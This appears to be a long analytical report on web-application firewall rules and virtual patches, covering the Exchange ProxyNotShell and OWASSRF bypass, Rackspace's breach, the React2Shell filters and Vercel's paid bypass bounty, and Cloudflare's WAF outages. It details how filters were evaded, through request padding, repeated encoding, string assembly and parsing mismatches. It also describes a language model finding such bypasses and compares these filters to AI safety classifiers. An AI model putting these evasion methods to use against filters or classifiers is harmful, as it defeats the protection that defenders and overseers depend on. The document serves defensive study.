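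The log that Microsoft (2022) kept on its Exchange team's blog lists three substantive changes, on October 4, 5 and 7. A fourth entry, for October 6, records only the removal of a stray space. On October 8, Microsoft also corrected its instructions for entering the URL rule by hand, according to a later BornCity post. ITPro's *Microsoft's third mitigation update for Exchange Server zero-day exploit bypassed within hours* claims that all of Microsoft's attempts failed within hours, but the last failure it describes concerns antivirus signatures, not the URL rule.

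The work these revisions required depended on how an administrator had installed the rule. Exchange 2016 and 2019 servers with Microsoft's emergency mitigation service switched on received each version automatically. Other administrators had to rerun a script or retype the rule. One user complained to BornCity's readers that several customers had trouble with new email profiles after installing the final rule. The complaint is weak evidence of false positives, because Microsoft knew of no effect on Exchange's functions and an ordinary profile setup request is unlikely to contain the word "powershell".

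Many administrators expected a code fix in Microsoft's regular updates of October 11. De Rooij (2022) warned in *Security Updates Exchange 2013-2019 (Oct2022)* that those updates did not address the two flaws. The fix came on November 8, 39 days after the first rule. Microsoft (2022) told customers in its release notes to install the update even if they already had the rule, because "mitigations are not actual code fixes". It also stopped recommending the rule that day.

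### A route outside the rule's reach

On December 20, the security company CrowdStrike described a way round even the final rule. Its investigators had been looking into several break-ins by Play, a ransomware group that encrypts victims' data and demands payment. They suspected ProxyNotShell, but found no sign in the servers' logs that the attackers had used CVE-2022-41040 to get in. The requests had come through Outlook Web Access (OWA), the part of Exchange for reading email in a browser.

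CrowdStrike's *OWASSRF* names the new method after OWA and server-side request forgery, which means tricking a server into sending a request on an attacker's behalf. The attacker uses OWA instead of Autodiscover to reach Remote PowerShell, then exploits CVE-2022-41082 as in ProxyNotShell. Microsoft's rule dropped a request only if its address contained both "autodiscover" and "powershell", so it didn't block the new requests, which didn't use Autodiscover.

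The earlier bypasses disguised a request that the rule was meant to block, and Microsoft could respond by loosening the pattern or decoding the text. OWASSRF reached Remote PowerShell by a different route, which the rule didn't cover, so the attackers didn't need to disguise the request. Blocking every request that contained "powershell" would have covered both routes, but it might also have shut out administrators who used the service legitimately.

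From October 2, Microsoft had also strongly advised customers to turn off remote PowerShell access for everyone except administrators, a measure closer to the second step that the attacks shared. With that access off, an ordinary user's stolen password should be of little use to the attacker, whichever route the request takes. CrowdStrike still recommended the measure in December. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is an output classifier, which can flag a harmful answer without recognizing the technique that produced it.

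CrowdStrike's researchers reproduced the new attack on servers without the November update but could not on servers that had it. They concluded that the OWA technique very likely exploited a third flaw, CVE-2022-41080, which Microsoft had fixed in the same update. Sophos' *Observing OWASSRF Exchange Exploitation Still* says the November fixes failed to contain the tactic, but CrowdStrike's direct comparison is stronger evidence. Microsoft also maintained that the attack bypassed the rule but not the update.

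CrowdStrike's logs also provide limited evidence that the rule helped. If Play's members had to find a new way in, the old one may have become harder to use. But the logs come only from servers where an attack succeeded, so they can't show how many attacks the rule stopped.

### Rackspace's decision to wait

One of the victims was Rackspace, a large American hosting company that ran Exchange for small and medium-sized businesses. It discovered the attack on December 2, which was 24 days after Microsoft released the update, and shut the service down. According to Rackspace (2023), the service had nearly 30,000 customers. The attackers had accessed mailbox files belonging to 27 of them. CrowdStrike, hired by Rackspace to investigate, found no evidence that anyone had viewed, taken or misused the contents.

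Most customers were harmed by losing their email. When Rackspace published its final update on January 5, more than half of the affected customers could download some or all of their old messages. The company moved customers to Microsoft 365, a migration it said it had already planned, and never rebuilt the service. According to Rackspace's *Update on Recent Cybersecurity Incident* (2022), the service brought in about 1% of the company's annual revenue. MSSP Alert's *Rackspace Ransomware Attack Losses Could Surpass $11M* reported that direct losses later reached nearly $11 million, of which Rackspace expected insurance to cover about $5.4 million.

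Rackspace had installed Microsoft's mitigation but not the November update. Karen O'Reilly-Smith, its chief security officer, said the company had held off because it feared the update would cause authentication errors, according to Dark Reading's *Rackspace Ransomware Incident Highlights Risks of Relying on Mitigation Alone* (2023). An outside adviser to the company said it had also held off because it already had the appropriate mitigations in place. Rackspace's chief product officer also told the *San Antonio Express-News* that the company had not applied the update because of reported problems, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rackspace Breach Linked to New Vulnerability*.

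The company denied that ProxyNotShell was the cause. It blamed a "zero-day exploit" associated with CVE-2022-41080 and complained that Microsoft had described that flaw only as a way for attackers to gain extra privileges, without mentioning that it could help them run commands remotely. Strictly speaking, the denial is correct, because ProxyNotShell consists of two flaws and the attackers used only one of them. But "zero-day" usually means that no fix exists, and although the exploit was new to defenders, a fix for the flaw had been available for more than three weeks.

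It is less certain how the attackers got a valid login. Tech Newsday's *Rackspace names Play ransomware as threat actor behind December attack* (2023) says they entered on November 29 with a customer's stolen credentials. That fits the method, which requires an account on the server, and Rackspace had many accounts to protect, with nearly 30,000 customers. The reports don't specify whether Rackspace's mitigations included turning off remote PowerShell for ordinary users, so it is unclear whether that measure failed or was missing.

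### The case for waiting

Like anyone who runs email for thousands of businesses, Rackspace had good reason to fear an update that might stop people from logging in. Microsoft's release notes listed only one known problem, a fault in a tool for viewing mail queues on Exchange 2013, but vendors often learn of problems from the first customers to install an update. The rule was already in place, had no known side effects and, as far as Rackspace knew, blocked the attack.

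The experts Dark Reading consulted disagreed about how widely this reasoning applies. Richard Stiennon, an industry analyst, pointed out that a company with 2,000 servers can't install an emergency patch on all of them in one day and would naturally apply a mitigation first. John Bambenek of Netenrich, a security company, thought mitigation was usually a good bet if it was "sound and complete", but that it took real expertise to judge whether it was. Mike Parkin of Vulcan Cyber, which sells vulnerability-management software, accepted mitigation without patching only when no patch exists or a technical obstacle prevents installing it. He allowed for delays while a company tests an update, but wanted them kept as short as possible.

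The same article cites a study by Edgescan, another vendor in this market, in which organizations took an average of 60 days to fix critical vulnerabilities, so 24 days was not slow by ordinary standards. But Microsoft knew that attackers were already exploiting ProxyNotShell and had urged customers to install the update immediately. It had also stopped recommending the rule on November 8, yet Rackspace was still relying on it.

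The warning could perhaps have been clearer, since "no longer recommended" might mean that the rule had stopped being safe or only that something better was available. Microsoft is more explicit on the page for its mitigation script, where it warns that mitigations can stop being enough against variations of an attack.

### Whether filters delay fixes

Until November 8, the rule was a stopgap while Microsoft wrote a code fix. Afterward, Rackspace used it instead of installing the fix. This is the weakened incentive Zeltser warned about, and delay gives attackers more time to find a bypass.

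One company's experience doesn't show how common this is, and Rackspace's decision became public only because it ended badly. Companies that relied on the rule and installed the update a month later without incident had no reason to announce it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how quickly organizations patched similar flaws with and without a mitigation available.

That comparison can't be made from the available figures on Exchange. In March 2021, Microsoft reported that 92% of vulnerable servers had either patches or mitigations against ProxyLogon, an earlier group of flaws, according to SANS's *NewsBites Drilldown for the Week Ending 26 March 2021* (2021). This figure combines servers that had the code fix with servers that had only a stopgap. That October, Rapid7 (2021) called patching for a family of Exchange flaws "woefully incomplete", but slow patching doesn't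 show that mitigations caused the delay. Edgescan's 60-day average doesn't separate the two groups either.

The strongest evidence that the rule contributed to Rackspace's delay is the company's own explanation. Rackspace might have waited anyway for fear of authentication errors, but without a mitigation it would have had to leave its servers open to a known attack or take them offline, and waiting with the rule in place looked much safer than either.

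That judgment was based only on the flaws Rackspace knew it had blocked. The November update also fixed CVE-2022-41080, a flaw the company had no filter for and did not know was important. Because the update bundled these fixes, Rackspace left that flaw unpatched when it postponed the update. Wang and colleagues had listed such bundling among the reasons administrators hesitate to install patches.

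## React2Shell in 2025 and the 20 paid bypasses of Vercel's firewall

Microsoft wrote its Exchange rule after attackers had started using the flaws. Several large hosting companies had filters running for React2Shell, a flaw in software behind many modern websites, before the public knew about it. One of them, Vercel, then paid outsiders about $1 million to find ways past its filter.

React is a library for building web pages, and its Server Components feature runs part of a site's code on the server. The server didn't properly check the data it received for this feature, so an attacker could send one crafted request, without logging in, and run their own code there (remote code execution). The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. Next.js, a popular framework that Vercel develops, includes the faulty code.

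### Filters before the announcement

The security researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw privately to Meta on November 29, 2025. According to React (2025), Meta confirmed it the next day, and by December 1 the developers had a fix and were working with hosting companies on temporary filters. Cloudflare switched on its rules in blocking mode at 17:00 GMT on December 2, for both free and paying customers (Cloudflare, 2025). Fastly released its own rule the same day and later turned it on for every customer of its newer WAF (Fastly, *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default*, 2025).

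React published the code fix and announced the flaw on December 3. Davidson's research partner, Sylvie Mayer, recalls on sylvie.fyi that Meta had scheduled the announcement for 7 a.m. Pacific time, which would mean Cloudflare's rules were in place 22 hours earlier. During those hours, Cloudflare saw no attempts to exploit the flaw. It had described the rules only as blocking unsafe deserialization, a general name for flaws in how programs rebuild objects from received data. On December 3, Cloudflare added React's name to the description and left the detection unchanged.

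A working public exploit appeared about 30 hours after the announcement, according to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (Davidson, 2025). Fake exploits had circulated before then, and some security scanners built on them wrongly reported that vulnerable sites were safe.

The filters may have shortened those 30 hours. Mayer is fairly sure that Amazon's published WAF rules helped other researchers work out the exploit, because several people who worked with the exploit's author told her the rules were a big clue. Her evidence is secondhand, but it is plausible because a rule that blocks an attack necessarily describes part of it. Publishing the rules lets customers inspect and adapt them, but it also gives attackers that description.

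Davidson and Mayer already had an exploit, and on December 3 they tried it on companies whose bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, allowed such tests. They soon got past some sites' homemade rules, but spent about ten hours trying to rewrite the exploit so that Cloudflare's rule wouldn't match it. They finally got past that rule by padding the request instead. Cloudflare's free service inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, while Next.js accepted up to a megabyte by default, so Mayer put about 500 kilobytes of junk before the part the rule would have matched. The same method worked on what appeared to be large paying customers, and Davidson reported it to Cloudflare that night.

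Miggo's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* reports that attackers, too, were using padding to get past several major vendors' filters. Cloudflare's work on raising its inspection limit led to an outage on December 5.

### Vercel's bounty

On December 4, Mayer tested a site without realizing that Vercel hosted it. She got past the firewall with a JavaScript trick, and the exploit worked. Vercel's staff had told the two researchers that the platform had further protections behind the firewall. By her account, Vercel's chief executive had also said several times that the firewall fully protected vulnerable sites.

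Vercel opened a public bounty for bypasses on the afternoon of December 5. HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, set it up in under six hours instead of the usual weeks. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* gives the reward as $50,000 for every unique technique, but its *React2Shell Security Bulletin* (2025) lists $25,000 for high-severity bypasses and $50,000 for critical ones.

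Vercel required researchers to prove a bypass by retrieving a secret value, or "flag", from a server that ran the vulnerable software. A request that got past the firewall but failed on the server did not count. *WAFFLED*, by Akhavani and colleagues, had set a similar but less strict condition, requiring only that the attack reach the application intact.

116 researchers sent 156 reports. Vercel validated 38 of them, found 20 unique techniques among them and paid about $1 million. The other 18 valid reports were presumably repeats or variants of those techniques. Vercel set the payouts high to compete with the black market and to recruit people who were going to probe the firewall anyway. It also shared the techniques with other hosting companies.

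For each report, Vercel's engineers went through the same steps:

1. They reproduced the bypass. Many reports depended on details that were easy to miss, and the engineers found AI models surprisingly good at picking these out.
2. They turned the bypass into an automated test, which now runs whenever anyone changes the firewall. A later update therefore can't reopen an old hole unnoticed.
3. They changed the rules until the firewall blocked the attack.
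4. They deployed the new rules worldwide and waited for the next report.

Vercel made 20 updates in the first 48 hours, and its average response time fell from two hours to thirty minutes per finding. The number of updates matches the number of paid techniques by coincidence. After the first weekend, Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, counted 15 unique issues and an expected payout of $750,000, in a post that leonardomso quoted on X. Some techniques must have needed more than one update, or the engineers also changed the rules for reports that earned nothing.

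Most reports arrived on the first day, fewer on the second, and a trickle of more sophisticated ones after that. Ubl noted in his post that the last successful attempt was 20 hours old, but researchers went on to find at least five more techniques. The program ran for about a week, and Mayer and Davidson were still submitting on the second-to-last day.

The thirty minutes also cover only the time after somebody reported a bypass. Before that, anyone who found the bypass could use it. The public exploit appeared about 27 hours before the bounty opened. Vercel had added rules on the morning of December 5, but each of the 20 techniques got past the firewall after those rules or later ones were added.

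Vercel's four steps don't include the kind of log-only trial OWASP recommends, and thirty minutes would leave little time for one. The risk of blocking legitimate requests was probably small at first, because few of them contain anything like the text the rules looked for, but it grew as the rules became broader.

### How researchers disguised the exploit

React2Shell depends on the `constructor` property that every JavaScript function has, which a program can use to turn text into running code. Vercel's firewall looked for text that refers to this property. Nobody has found a version of the exploit that works without the property, so it seems to be the kind of necessary condition that OWASP tells rule writers to look for. But the firewall can't observe the server using the property, so it has to search the request for text that leads to this use, and an attacker can write that text in many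 ways.

One way is to encode it. React receives this data as JSON, which lets a sender replace any character with a numeric code. Most WAFs decode these codes before they search, which Microsoft's Exchange rule initially did not do. An attacker can encode the codes themselves, so that decoding once produces more codes instead of readable text. This normally fails because the server also decodes only once and gets the same harmless string as the firewall.

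Davidson and Mayer found a way to make React decode the same string repeatedly. If the firewall decoded text three times, they could encode it four times and have React decode all four layers. The same method would defeat any fixed limit on the firewall's decoding. Mayer lists two successful versions of this bypass, the second "two levels deeper" than the first, which suggests that Vercel initially responded by raising the limit.

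The lasting solution was recursive decoding, in which the firewall decodes the text until another round changes nothing, then searches it. Adding another layer of encoding doesn't help the attacker, because the firewall removes that layer too. The process always ends because each code is longer than the character it represents, so every round that changes the text also shortens it. Vercel says this closed the whole class of bypass, and the logic supports that claim for this form of encoding.

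Decoding could not stop attacks that assembled the forbidden text from harmless pieces, because the complete text never appeared in the request. Davidson and Mayer used ordinary functions on the server to join the pieces after they had passed the firewall. Vercel responded by looking for text that the exploit needed at an earlier stage.

Other teams exploited parsing discrepancies. Hacktron's *$170k in Bypasses* (2026) describes five bypasses by one security company's team, most of which made the firewall and the server disagree about where a form's fields began or how to read their characters. The simplest used a header that the firewall couldn't read, because the firewall forwarded any request it failed to parse. From outside, the team worked out how Vercel changed its approach:

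| Stage | How the firewall read the form | If it couldn't read it | Where it searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | Split it into fields and decoded each value | Let the request through | Field values |
| Half a day later | Split it into fields and decoded each value twice | Blocked the request | Field values |
| Last version Hacktron saw | Decoded the whole body twice without splitting it | Did not apply | The whole body |

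In the last version, the firewall searched the whole request, so it no longer had to parse the fields the same way as the server. HTTP-Normalizer, the *WAFFLED* prototype, addresses the same problem by making both sides parse alike, while Vercel removed the parsing step. Vercel's approach takes more processing time and could increase false positives, because the firewall also searches parts of the request that the server would ignore. Hacktron still saw the firewall decoding only twice, so Vercel probably added recursive decoding later.

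Hacktron also tested whether Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could have found the bypasses. The model did poorly when it had to guess how the firewall worked from outside. When given the team's reconstruction of the firewall's source code and tools for sending test requests, it found every bypass the team had found by hand and, with the right prompting, a few more. This test was easier than the original challenge because Hacktron had built the reconstruction from bypasses it already knew. But a vendor has its own source code and could run such a search before releasing a rule, perhaps for much less than $50,000 per bypass.

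### Twenty techniques or 23

Mayer writes that Vercel paid for 23 unique bypasses, five of them hers and Davidson's, while Vercel reports 20 techniques. Mayer was probably counting paid submissions, while Vercel was counting techniques. The five include both versions of the repeated-encoding trick, which Vercel's article describes as one technique with one remedy. A few more pairs like this would account for the difference.

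The total paid doesn't show whether Vercel paid for 20 bypasses or 23. At $50,000 each, 20 bounties come to $1 million and 23 come to $1.15 million. Vercel's article gives the total as both "$1 million" and "over $1 million", and Vercel repeated "over $1 million" when it announced a later program. Some bypasses may also have earned less than $50,000. Hacktron's team describes five bypasses but received $170,000, which is less than the $250,000 that five full bounties would come to.

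### A defense inside the application

While researchers attacked the firewall, Vercel was also adding a defense behind it. Vercel changed the runtime, the software that executes JavaScript code, so that it blocks attempts to turn text into code through the `constructor` property while React is building a page. The exploit can still reach the server, but its last step fails.

None of the disguises helps against this defense, because the server must eventually decode and reassemble the text for the attack to work, and the runtime acts at that point. Vercel expected that no legitimate application would need the blocked operation. A trial on real applications supported this, so the company saw little risk of breaking customers' sites.

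Deno, which makes its own JavaScript runtime, shipped such a defense first. Vercel adapted the idea for Node.js, the runtime most of its customers use, and shared the result with other hosting providers. Cloudflare Workers, an application hosting service, was immune from the start because its runtime lacked a feature the exploit needs.

This runtime mitigation leaves React's faulty handling of data in place and doesn't inspect requests, so it is neither a code fix nor a virtual patch in OWASP's sense. It most resembles Microsoft's advice to turn off remote PowerShell for ordinary Exchange users, which also disabled a step that different attacks shared. Exchange administrators had to apply that advice themselves, but Vercel controlled the machines its customers' sites ran on. jrsyo, an engineer at Vercel, described on X how his team replaced the runtime for a vast number of old deployments.

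By December 19, when Vercel first disclosed the mitigation, it covered 96% of the platform's traffic. Vercel did not say when the mitigation began. Mayer's successful attack on December 4 indicates that at least one site lacked it that day. The bounty's test server must also have lacked it, or nobody could have retrieved the flag.

### Was the firewall "highly effective"?

Vercel says its firewall blocked more than 6 million attempts to exploit vulnerable sites in the weeks after the announcement, including 2.3 million in one 24-hour period. This number alone doesn't show how well the firewall worked, because it excludes the attacks the firewall missed.

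Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports that 99% of the requests that triggered the company's React2Shell rules were smaller than about 67 kilobytes. This figure doesn't measure how common padding was, because a request with enough padding would have avoided the rules and stayed out of the statistics.

A second layer can supply the missing number. Whenever an attack got past Vercel's firewall and tried to run code on a protected site, the runtime mitigation stopped it and alerted the security team. Vercel could then calculate the firewall's miss rate:

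miss rate = attacks stopped by the runtime ÷ (attacks blocked by the firewall + attacks stopped by the runtime)

Vercel published the number of blocked attacks, 6 million, but not the number of alerts, which outsiders would need to estimate the miss rate. The rate would be 0.01% with 600 alerts and about 1% with 60,000. Vercel says only that the logs support "high confidence" that the firewall was "highly effective", so outsiders have to trust the company's judgment of its own product.

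Even with the number of alerts, the logs would have gaps. They don't show what happened before Vercel installed the mitigation, and the firewall was weakest in the first days. They also leave out the remaining 4% of traffic, which could represent more than 4% of sites if those sites were mostly small. Finally, they record only attacks that used the blocked operation. This matters little for React2Shell because nobody has found another way to run code through it, but it would matter more for a flaw that attackers could exploit in several ways.

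A miss rate counted by request also gives a lot of weight to automated scanners. Several of the most common identifying labels on the requests Cloudflare blocked belonged to scanning tools, and some named a company's security team. Many of the blocked requests were probably from defenders checking for vulnerable sites, often with the same few exploits. As with open-appsec, a low miss rate would be weak evidence of protection against a skilled attacker.

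The outside evidence comes mostly from the period that the logs may not cover. Mayer got through to a real customer's site on December 4. Wiz, a cloud-security company, detected the first victims of criminal attacks early on December 5, and the US government's cybersecurity agency added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities the same day. The Wiz and agency reports show that attacks were succeeding somewhere on the internet, but not that they had got past Vercel's firewall. Miggo's report of padding attacks concerns major vendors' firewalls in general.

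Vercel's advice was more cautious than its later claim. On December 6, it strongly encouraged the owners of any site that had been online and unpatched at 1 p.m. Pacific time on December 4 to replace their passwords and keys. It also told them they couldn't tell for certain whether anyone had exploited their sites. Vercel would hardly have needed to give this advice if it had been sure that the firewall had stopped every attack, though a careful company would give it even if it knew of no break-ins.

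The claim is believable for mass scanning after the runtime mitigation was in place, but it has little support for the first few days. The 20 bypasses Vercel paid for suggest that a capable attacker with a working exploit could have got past the firewall in that period. Vercel had advance notice, help from React's developers and control over the servers behind its firewall, so most WAF operators would probably have done worse.

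AI developers who use separate input and output classifiers can attempt a similar measurement by counting the harmful answers that the output classifier catches after the input classifier has let the question through. The count would be less reliable than Vercel's. Both classifiers judge text, so the same disguise might fool both, whereas the runtime mitigation doesn't interpret the request at all.

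### Further rules and an incomplete code fix

Unlike in the Exchange case, customers had a code fix on the day they learned of the flaw, so the filters only had to protect them until they installed it. React warned them not to depend on the hosts' temporary measures. Vercel refused new deployments of vulnerable versions, showed warnings to affected customers and released a tool that updated their applications. It also warned that older copies of a site could still be online and vulnerable after the owner had updated the main one. Vercel's measures made it harder to rely on a mitigation while postponing an update, as Rackspace had done, at least for customers who were still working on their sites.

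Cloudflare added a second rule, labeled "RCE Bypass", for variants that its original rule had missed, and improved the new rule on December 10. It also gave paying customers a rule for detecting scanners. Between December 3 and December 11, the company recorded 582 million hits on its React2Shell rules, with a peak of 12.7 million in one hour.

The publicity also led researchers to examine the surrounding code, where they found two more flaws within days. CVE-2025-55183 could expose a site's source code, and CVE-2025-55184 could freeze its server. The hosts again acted first, with filters in place on December 10, a day before the fixes came out (React, 2025). Cloudflare released two generic rules on December 10 without naming the flaws, and left one of them off by default. It released rules for each flaw on December 11.

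The code fix for the freezing flaw was incomplete. The remaining problem received its own number, CVE-2025-67779, and sites that had just installed the first fix needed a second. Cloudflare lists the same WAF rule for both the original flaw and CVE-2025-67779.

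## Cloudflare's outages and the cost of keeping filter rules

Early notice and the ability to change its network's settings within seconds helped Cloudflare get its React2Shell rules running almost a day before the flaw became public. Making changes that quickly is risky because visitors to a customer's site connect to Cloudflare's servers, which inspect each request and pass it on. A mistake there can take down sites whose own servers are working normally. Work on the WAF has led to such outages twice, in July 2019 and December 2025.

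### The regular expression of July 2019

On July 2, 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a minor change to the rules against cross-site scripting. Within minutes, the change overloaded processors across the company's network. Visitors to its customers' sites got error pages for 27 minutes, and at one point Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, traced the overload to one regular expression in the company's WAF, which he had written years earlier.

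A regular expression is a pattern for matching text, like the `^[0-9]+$` in OWASP's rule for reqID. The costly part of Cloudflare's pattern amounted to this:

```
.*.*=.*
```

Since `.*` matches any run of characters, even an empty one, the pattern matches any line of text that contains an equals sign, and a single `.*` before the sign would have done the same job. With two, there are many ways to divide the text between them. The matching program gives each `.*` as many characters as possible. If the rest of the pattern then fails, the program goes back, takes one character away and tries again, which is called backtracking. For the text `x=x`, it needs six attempts to find the equals sign:

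| First `.*` | Second `.*` | Next character | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x=x` | nothing | none left | fails |
| `x=` | `x` | none left | fails |
| `x=` | nothing | `x` | fails |
| `x` | `=x` | none left | fails |
| `x` | `=` | `x` | fails |
| `x` | nothing | `=` | matches |

Graham-Cumming counted every small operation and got 23 steps for this text. The count rose to 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three, and 555 with 20. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the sign, so 1,000 x's would take about a million steps, and doubling a long text roughly quadruples the work. Text without an equals sign takes more steps, because the program has to try every division before it can stop. A string of 20 x's alone took 4,067.

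In 1968 Ken Thompson published a matching method that follows all possible matches at once and reads each character only once, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the length of the text. After the outage, Cloudflare planned to switch to a matching program with this kind of guarantee.

The new rule was in log-only mode, so it could not block anyone, but the WAF still had to run it to find out what it would block. The trial therefore used as much processor time as full deployment would have. Cloudflare's automated tests sent the WAF a large collection of requests to check that it blocked the right ones, but did not check how much processor time it used. A safeguard against runaway regular expressions would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier while rewriting the WAF to use less processor time.

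### A fast route for rules

Cloudflare released its ordinary software in stages over hours or days. A new version went to the company's own employees, then to a small group of nonpaying customers, then to three test locations with both paying and nonpaying customers, and then to the rest of the world. Changes to WAF rules skipped these stages by design, because Cloudflare had to respond quickly to new attacks. They usually reached every machine in under three seconds.

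OWASP recommends approving virtual patches as quickly as antivirus updates, and argues that they need less testing than code fixes because they don't modify the source code. That is a fair argument about the application, but Cloudflare's rule disabled the filter, which every request had to pass through to reach the application. The July change wasn't urgent, and Graham-Cumming's list of 11 contributing causes includes the procedure that let a routine change go worldwide at once.

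The plan for undoing a rule change required engineers to build the whole WAF twice, which was too slow. They decided to turn the WAF off everywhere instead, but had trouble reaching the controls because Cloudflare's internal login service depended on the failed network. They turned the WAF off at 14:07 GMT, and customers' sites were back by 14:09. The WAF stayed off until 14:52, leaving the sites without its protection for 45 minutes, longer than the outage itself. Cloudflare's other defenses kept running.

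Afterward, Cloudflare restored the missing safeguard and inspected all 3,868 managed rules by hand. It also planned to release rules in stages, while keeping instant release for attacks in progress. Graham-Cumming believed the changes would prevent any repeat.

### The React2Shell change of December 2025

The next WAF failure had a different cause but spread just as fast. On December 5, 2025, from 08:47 to 09:12 GMT, nearly every request to the affected sites returned an error. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served. Cloudflare (2025) describes the following chain of events:

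1. Engineers began raising the WAF's inspection limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte, to match Next.js's default and protect more React users, and rolled out this change gradually.
2. They noticed that an internal tool for testing WAF rules couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at that moment, so they decided to turn it off.
3. They did this with a kill switch meant for disabling faulty rules in a hurry. Its changes reach the whole network within seconds.
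4. The tool depended on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules, and nobody had ever used the kill switch on a rule of that type. Cloudflare's older proxy software correctly skipped the other set, then tried to read its results. There were none, and the software failed.

The bug had been in Cloudflare's older proxy software for years, but was not in the newer version. The outage hit only customers who were still on the older version and had the company's main ruleset switched on.

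The engineers had treated the larger inspection limit as the risky change and the shutdown of an unused tool as harmless. They followed the standard procedure for the kill switch. A staged release would probably have exposed the bug on a small part of the network, but a kill switch that takes hours to work isn't much use in an emergency. The fast system also helped restore service about a minute after engineers reversed the change.

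### Slower changes and safer failures

Cloudflare was already reviewing the fast system after an automatic update to a machine-learning classifier that identifies bots brought down much of its network for about two hours and ten minutes on November 18. AI developers face a similar risk, since a classifier update can disable a whole service even if nobody changes the system behind the classifier.

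Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan published two weeks after the December outage, says near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". The company promised to release configuration changes in stages, as it already did with software. A follow-up in spring 2026, also titled *Code Orange*, reports that most internal configuration changes now go through a system called Snapstone, which releases them in stages, monitors for problems and automatically reverses them if any occur. More than 200 people took part in a drill on the emergency controls.

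Cloudflare also changed what happens when a component breaks. If a new configuration is unreadable, the software keeps using the last one that worked. If that isn't available, some components "fail open", letting traffic through without the missing check, while others stop it. Failing open keeps sites online but also lets attacks through, as Hacktron's team found when Vercel's firewall forwarded requests it couldn't parse. In October 2026, Cloudflare gave customers some control over this choice by letting them write rules that detect when a security check has failed on a request and either block the request or let it through.

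Outages are conspicuous but short. A 25-minute outage lasts about 0.005% of a year, while Cloudflare's default rules wrongly blocked 0.06% of legitimate requests in Check Point's test. Over a year, that error rate would block as many legitimate requests as about five hours of complete outage. The comparison is rough, because an outage shuts out everyone at once and a false positive may affect only one action on one page, but it is a reason to take false positives as seriously as outages.

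### Seventeen releases in ten weeks

In the 60 days before the 2019 outage, Cloudflare's rule team handled 476 change requests, or one every three hours. The company's public changelog for August 4 to October 14, 2026 lists 17 rule releases, five of them marked as emergencies.

Under the normal schedule in Cloudflare's *WAF changelog overview*, a new rule spends its first week in log-only mode while customers check their logs for false positives. The following week, it switches to its intended action, usually blocking. A revised rule runs as a separate beta version before it replaces the original. Emergency releases fall outside this schedule. In all five emergency releases between August and October, the new rules blocked requests from the start.

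A trial doesn't catch every problem. On August 25, Cloudflare replaced one of its cross-site scripting rules with a version that had been tested in beta, then reversed the change on September 15. Other rules are withdrawn before they block any traffic. In one weekly release from September 2025, Cloudflare moved three new rules from log-only mode to disabled, though customers can still switch them on. False positives are a likely reason in both cases, but the changelog doesn't include a reason.

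In March 2025, Cloudflare released a rule to block attacks on CVE-2025-29927, a Next.js flaw that let outsiders get past a site's login checks. Legitimate requests then failed on some sites that used outside login services, so Cloudflare made the rule optional. Vulnerable sites had to install the code fix or turn on a rule that might lock out their own users.

Cloudflare faced the same choice again in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes the changelog. It released six rules for a flaw called Java4Shell in log-only mode because they risked false positives, and left customers to turn on blocking if they needed it. Cloudflare had also just revised its rules for a group of flaws in the programming language PHP three times in a week. Like Vercel's revisions, these followed reports from researchers in a public hacking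 challenge.

### Old rules and new flaws

Frequent releases leave a growing stock of old rules, and some remain useful. In May 2026, React's developers and Vercel disclosed another group of flaws, including one that attackers could use to freeze a server. Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* says that two existing rules covered that flaw. Cloudflare had written one for the similar flaw of December 2025 and the other for a later flaw. Both rules looked for the general pattern of the attack, so they also matched attacks on the new flaw.

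The company's assessment of all 12 advisories was less encouraging:

| Could a WAF rule help? | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Existing rules already covered the flaw | 1 |
| Cloudflare was still investigating | 2 |
| Customers could write a rule for their own site, but one for all sites might break applications | 5 |
| Cloudflare could not safely offer a rule | 4 |

For the five flaws in the third row, customers who wanted a filter had to write and test it themselves. Cloudflare strongly recommended installing the code fixes.

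### Tuning and exceptions

A rule that works on most sites can still block legitimate requests on others. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* explains that a new installation of Core Rule Set has no information about the applications behind it. On a forum for programmers, for example, users may post SQL queries that look exactly like SQL injection.

When a rule blocks harmless requests, an administrator can add a rule exclusion, which turns the rule off either completely or only for a certain field or address. The forum's owner could stop checking the text of posts for SQL but keep checking the login form. This preserves most of the protection, but somebody has to read the logs, decide which blocked requests were harmless and find the rule that blocked each one.

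The amount of tuning depends partly on how strict the rules are. Core Rule Set has four "paranoia levels", each adding rules to the one below. netnea's tutorial *Handling False Positives with the OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* warns that the higher levels can produce thousands of false alarms. OWASP CRS's *Working with paranoia levels* (2021) says tuning can be "a substantial amount of work" on a complex site. It's hard to be more exact about the burden because there are few independent figures on staff time or on how many WAFs stay in log-only mode permanently.

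An administrator who upgrades to version 4 of the Core Rule Set has to repeat some of the tuning, even if the site was running smoothly. Version 4 moved some rules to a lower paranoia level, so they now run on sites that didn't use them before. According to *Migrating CRS 3 to 4* (2026), most of the new matches come from rules against SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The ready-made exclusions for popular applications also have new rule numbers and may cover more or less than the old ones.

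According to Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025), the company withdrew its one-megabyte inspection limit for paying customers because of false positives. The limit went back to 8 kilobytes for the two cheaper paid plans and 128 kilobytes for the most expensive. Free customers kept the one-megabyte limit because they weren't having the same trouble. Paying customers could still request the higher limit, but by default an attacker needed much less padding to get past their WAF than past a free customer's.

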